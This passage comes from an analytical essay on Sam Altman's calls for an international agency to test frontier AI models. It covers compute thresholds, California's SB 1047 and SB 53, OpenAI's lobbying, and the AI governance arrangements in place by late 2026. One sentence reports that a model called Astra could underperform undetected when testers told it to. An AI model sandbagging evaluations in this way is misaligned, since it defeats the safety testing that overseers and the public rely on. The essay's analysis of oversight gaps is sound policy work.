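OpenAI's growth seems to support Altman's view that weights are only part of the business. When introducing Altman, Calacanis cited reported revenue of $2 billion a year. OpenAI put the figure above $20 billion at the end of 2025. ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025, and much of that growth came after R1 became free to download.

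These numbers can't separate the effect of the product from that of the weights, though, because OpenAI was improving both. Anthropic's success also suggests that a famous chatbot isn't the only way to make money. Cloutier and colleagues put its annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026 and attribute it to coding and other agent work, where customers care a great deal about how good the model is.

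In Mozilla's survey of developers, more use open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), but open models reach production 12 percentage points less often. Only 17% complain that open models perform too poorly. More mention the cost of computers, security, maintenance and the difficulty of deployment. Palihapitiya expected people to pay for those things, and a company that sells a finished service takes care of them.

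The hosts' best argument is that open models are cheaper. AISI estimates that one long run of a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro didn't get as far, but at that price a customer could afford many more attempts. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, were open. OpenRouter's customers shop around, and its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT directly, so they show which models people choose when switching is easy.

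Altman's best argument is that many customers want the newest capabilities and will pay for them. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional work, which means it would win about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. But this is an argument for having the best weights, and Altman had told the hosts that OpenAI wasn't trying to make those. His claim about the product would be properly tested only if an open model caught up and stayed level, and OpenAI's customers then had to decide whether to leave.

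## An international agency to test the most powerful models

Whoever ends up with the best models, Altman wanted someone outside the company to test the most dangerous ones. His argument on the podcast went like this:

1. Before long, frontier systems will be able to cause "significant global harm", and the damage could reach far beyond one country.
2. An international agency should therefore look at the most powerful systems and make sure they get reasonable safety testing.
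3. It should test what a model does, as regulators test aircraft, and not read its source code or go through its weights.
4. An agency can keep up with the technology. A detailed law would be wrong within 12 months, even if true experts wrote it.
5. The agency could ignore any model trained on a computer costing less than $10 billion, or even $100 billion, which would spare startups.

He was also "super nervous" about overreach. He thought governments could get regulation wrong by doing "even a little too much" as well as by doing too little.

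Altman compared the agency to global oversight of nuclear weapons and synthetic biology, but only nuclear technology has much global oversight. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites, while the Biological Weapons Convention, the main treaty against germ warfare, has no inspectors.

Aircraft testing is also more intrusive than the conversation suggested. Aviation regulators examine a plane's design and the maker's evidence that its software works, as well as how the plane flies. Altman was right that an inspector would learn very little from reading a model's weights one by one. But output tests can miss things too. For example, Astra could underperform undetected when testers told it to.

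The main American AI rule at the time of Altman's 12-month prediction was short-lived, but not for the reason he gave. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications). Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. California has since put the same threshold into law. Elections can change agencies too. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI and gave it a new mission.

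### Where licensing and the IAEA came from

Altman had proposed licensing a year before the podcast. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a May 2023 Senate hearing, he called for a new agency to license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to withdraw a licence. He also wanted independent audits, and tests that a model "has to pass before it can be deployed". Asked where to set the threshold, he said computing power would be the easiest measure but he preferred capability, such as being able to help create new biological agents. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he asked for slightly weaker "licensing or registration requirements".

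The IAEA model comes from OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, published six days after the hearing. It proposed an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Systems below a high threshold would need no licences or audits.

Altman asked for less on the podcast than he had in 2023. He still called for testing but no longer for a licence, and he described auditing "all of your source code" as one of the crazy proposals.

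He also never said what should happen to a model that failed the tests, and none of the hosts asked. The two agencies he used as comparisons have different powers. The IAEA can report a violation but can't close a plant, and International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* noted that an AI agency built the same way might not be able to shut down a company. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), however, can ground aircraft.

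### The hosts' objections

Calacanis's charge of regulatory capture applies to an agency's staff and tests as well as to the cost of lawyers and lobbyists. An agency needs staff who understand frontier models, and most such people work for the companies it would regulate. Those companies also know best which tests are practical, so the official tests would tend to resemble what they already do. International Business Times reported that Safiya Noble, a UCLA professor, complained after the 2023 hearing that Congress was letting chief executives have "the terms that are most favorable to them".

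Altman conceded that regulatory capture had got "super bad in other areas" and offered the cost threshold as his answer. The threshold addresses the burden on startups but not the question of who writes the tests. It also protects a startup only while it stays small. Anthropic, a startup in 2021, has since needed computers in the $10 billion class to compete with OpenAI.

Friedberg feared government audits, and Altman disliked them too. The fear was reasonable in principle, because officials who could inspect a company's code and withhold their "checkmark" might leak trade secrets or delay a release for political reasons, and the company could do little about it.

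Friedberg overstated what the California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have done. Under the final text, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it didn't require an official to approve each release first. The draft available in May differed in many details, but it had no approval step either.

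There is stronger evidence for Friedberg's warning of a "dark ages" than he gave. When Senator Lindsey Graham suggested licensing to Altman in 2023, he used the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as his example. The commission opened in 1975, and none of the reactors that builders first applied for after that produced power until 2023. High costs and weak demand also contributed. Still, a safety agency can oversee an industry that has almost stopped building without the public ever seeing what it has missed.

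Altman's answer was to keep the testing narrow. He wanted it only where "significant loss of human life" was a serious possibility.

### What a $10 billion line would cover

Altman's threshold of $10 billion or $100 billion refers to the price of the computer, not the price of training one model on it. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on chips for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and the site's developers had raised about $15 billion for the buildings, which makes about $55 billion in total. Amazon announced its Indiana site for Anthropic at $11 billion, and Meta has arranged $27 billion of financing for one in Louisiana. A $10 billion threshold would therefore cover the leading American AI developers in 2026, but a $100 billion threshold would cover none of these three sites.

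Lawmakers have set their thresholds far lower, and mostly count the operations used in training:

| Law | Threshold |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations; heavier duties for developers with revenue over $500 million |

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the EU's threshold covers a model that Altman thought posed no material threat.

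*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, in the AGORA archive of AI laws, defines a computing cluster as one that can do at least 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the Californian threshold of 10^26 operations in 1 million seconds, or just under 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, it would take about a month. The cluster would need about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2024, each of which does roughly 10^15 operations a second. At around $30,000 each, the chips would cost $3 billion. Even with buildings and networking, the total would be well under Altman's lower figure.

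The gap in training cost is also large. If a $10 billion computer lasts four years and a training run occupies it for three months, the run uses a sixteenth of the computer's value, or $625 million. That is more than six times the figure in SB 1047.

A high cost threshold would exempt startups, as Altman wanted, but it would also exempt dangerous models that are cheap to train. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on 2,048 chips, worth perhaps $60 million, and R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1. The capability threshold Altman preferred in 2023 was better for this reason, although a developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do until it has trained it. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

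### OpenAI's position since the interview

Three months after the podcast, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. OpenAI (2024) argued that national security was a federal matter and that "a patchwork of state laws" would hold back innovation. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He had a point, since OpenAI mainly objected to a state doing the regulating, which fits Altman's fear of separate state laws. But the bill also included a public body that could adapt, which Altman had asked for. According to a California Assembly analysis, a state division could update the definition of a covered model from 2027.

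Altman testified in the Senate again in May 2025. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI", and Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarised this as opposition to making developers vet their own systems before release, which is broader than what Cruz asked. Later in the hearing, Altman denied that self-regulation was enough and said "some policy is good", though he had become more afraid of it going too far. He also repeated the aircraft comparison.

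*A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by thezvi, quotes the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who saw a switch from Altman's 2023 position. Wildeford was right, because a licence that depends on passing tests before deployment is prior approval. The word "heavy-handed" left Altman room to say that he opposed only a bad version of prior approval, but he didn't describe a good one.

That August, OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* urged California to align its rules with federal and global ones. The state passed SB 53 the next month. The California Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Large developers don't need permission to release a model, but they must publish a safety framework, which they may redact to protect trade secrets, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

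In 2026 OpenAI began asking for more regulation. In May its policy chief, Chris Lehane, backed a global body led by the US with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In June OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed federal rules based on the new state laws, with a stronger CAISI to test models.

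The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found large gaps in the blueprint. CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release, but it couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Many of the necessary tests don't exist yet. The blueprint would also override state laws, perhaps before the federal system was working. Eight days later, Anthropic published a rival plan that would let the government block or reverse a deployment, much as the FAA can ground a plane.

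OpenAI's international proposals also grew. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", which Altman hadn't mentioned on the podcast. In the Financial Times on 1 July, Altman proposed a US-led forum. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that it would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to countries and companies that followed the rules. Access to the technology would give countries a reason to join, but the US, whose companies sell it, would lead the forum.

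In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory federal rules for the "handful" of leading laboratories. Lehane wanted the states to carry on until Congress acted. He listed SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois among those OpenAI had supported, and endorsed four more California bills. One requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards. He admitted that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of these bills before, and said it had changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities.

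Lehane also promised that OpenAI would argue for countries to take compatible approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. The idea wasn't entirely new, since the company's 2023 post had suggested a yearly limit on how fast AI capability could grow.

### Statements and lobbying

Critics doubt that OpenAI wants the rules it asks for. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, told his followers that tech companies have long said one thing while paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". Axios reports that he said OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Lehane wrote at about the same time that OpenAI supports audits in Massachusetts.

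Bores has reason to be suspicious, because Leading the Future, a political group that favours the AI industry, campaigned against him when he ran for Congress. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Brockman has been the group's biggest donor and that people consider Lehane a force behind it. OpenAI now says it has supported the RAISE Act. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Goldman that OpenAI had tried to intimidate critics of its position during the debate over SB 53.

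OpenAI may have changed its mind, as the events of 2026 gave it good reasons to. Spending money to get a binding law through Congress, including parts it dislikes, would be better evidence of that than its essays.

### Sacks in government

Sacks, one of the podcast's four hosts, became the White House's AI and crypto adviser in January 2025. He helped write the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which favoured deregulation but kept a role for CAISI in testing frontier models for national security risks. He also pushed to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws that July. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

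In October 2025, Sacks also made the capture argument, but against Anthropic, which he accused of using fear to bring about regulatory capture. He left the adviser's job in March 2026 to co-chair the president's council on science and technology.

His record was closest to Friedberg's position on the podcast, though he and Altman wanted much the same thing on state laws. The administration became stricter with frontier models only after he left, but more likely because of the models themselves than because of his departure. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials judged it similarly capable.

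### What exists in December 2026

Altman told Axios that after his 2023 testimony he had expected Congress to set up a basic framework for advanced AI, but it hasn't. The government reviewed Astra before release under a voluntary scheme that can give officials up to 30 days' access to a model. Altman called the review productive and said about taking part, "we of course did it". The White House doesn't plan to publish the scheme's rules, so outsiders can't tell what officials test or what would worry them.

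| Arrangement | International? | Binding? | Able to stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pre-release review | No | No | No |
| US export controls | No | Yes | In practice, yes |
| SB 53 | No | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | Within the EU | Yes | Yes, in the EU |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Yes | No | No |
| UN panel and dialogue | Yes | No | No |
| US–China dialogue | Two countries | No | No |

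The European Commission is the closest equivalent to the agency Altman proposed. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But it doesn't approve models before release, and it can't stop a company from releasing one outside the EU.

The network of safety institutes, which dates from November 2024, includes the American and British institutes and runs joint testing exercises. Its members have the skills Altman's agency would need, but as a group they have no authority over developers. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments, but neither tests models. The US announced its dialogue with China in September 2026, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on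 the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details.

### China and the problem of checking

The US government's main argument against slowing down is that China would carry on. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause in September because "the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. This is a serious argument against a long pause by the US alone, because Chinese open models are only months behind. It is a much weaker argument against testing, since a 30-day review would use up little of that lead. It is also a reason to want an agreement that includes China, if each side could check that the other was complying.

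Nobody yet knows how to monitor AI development well. Inspectors can visit an enrichment plant and measure its uranium, but, as SiliconANGLE points out, outsiders see little of what happens inside a data centre. In 2023 OpenAI suggested tracking computing power and energy use. That would help inspectors find the largest sites, because a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. It wouldn't show whether the chips were being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

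In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Pachocki, said in a statement, quoted by Nolan, that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. Without the tools, an agency could start testing models that companies hand over, but it could not find a model that a company or government had kept hidden.
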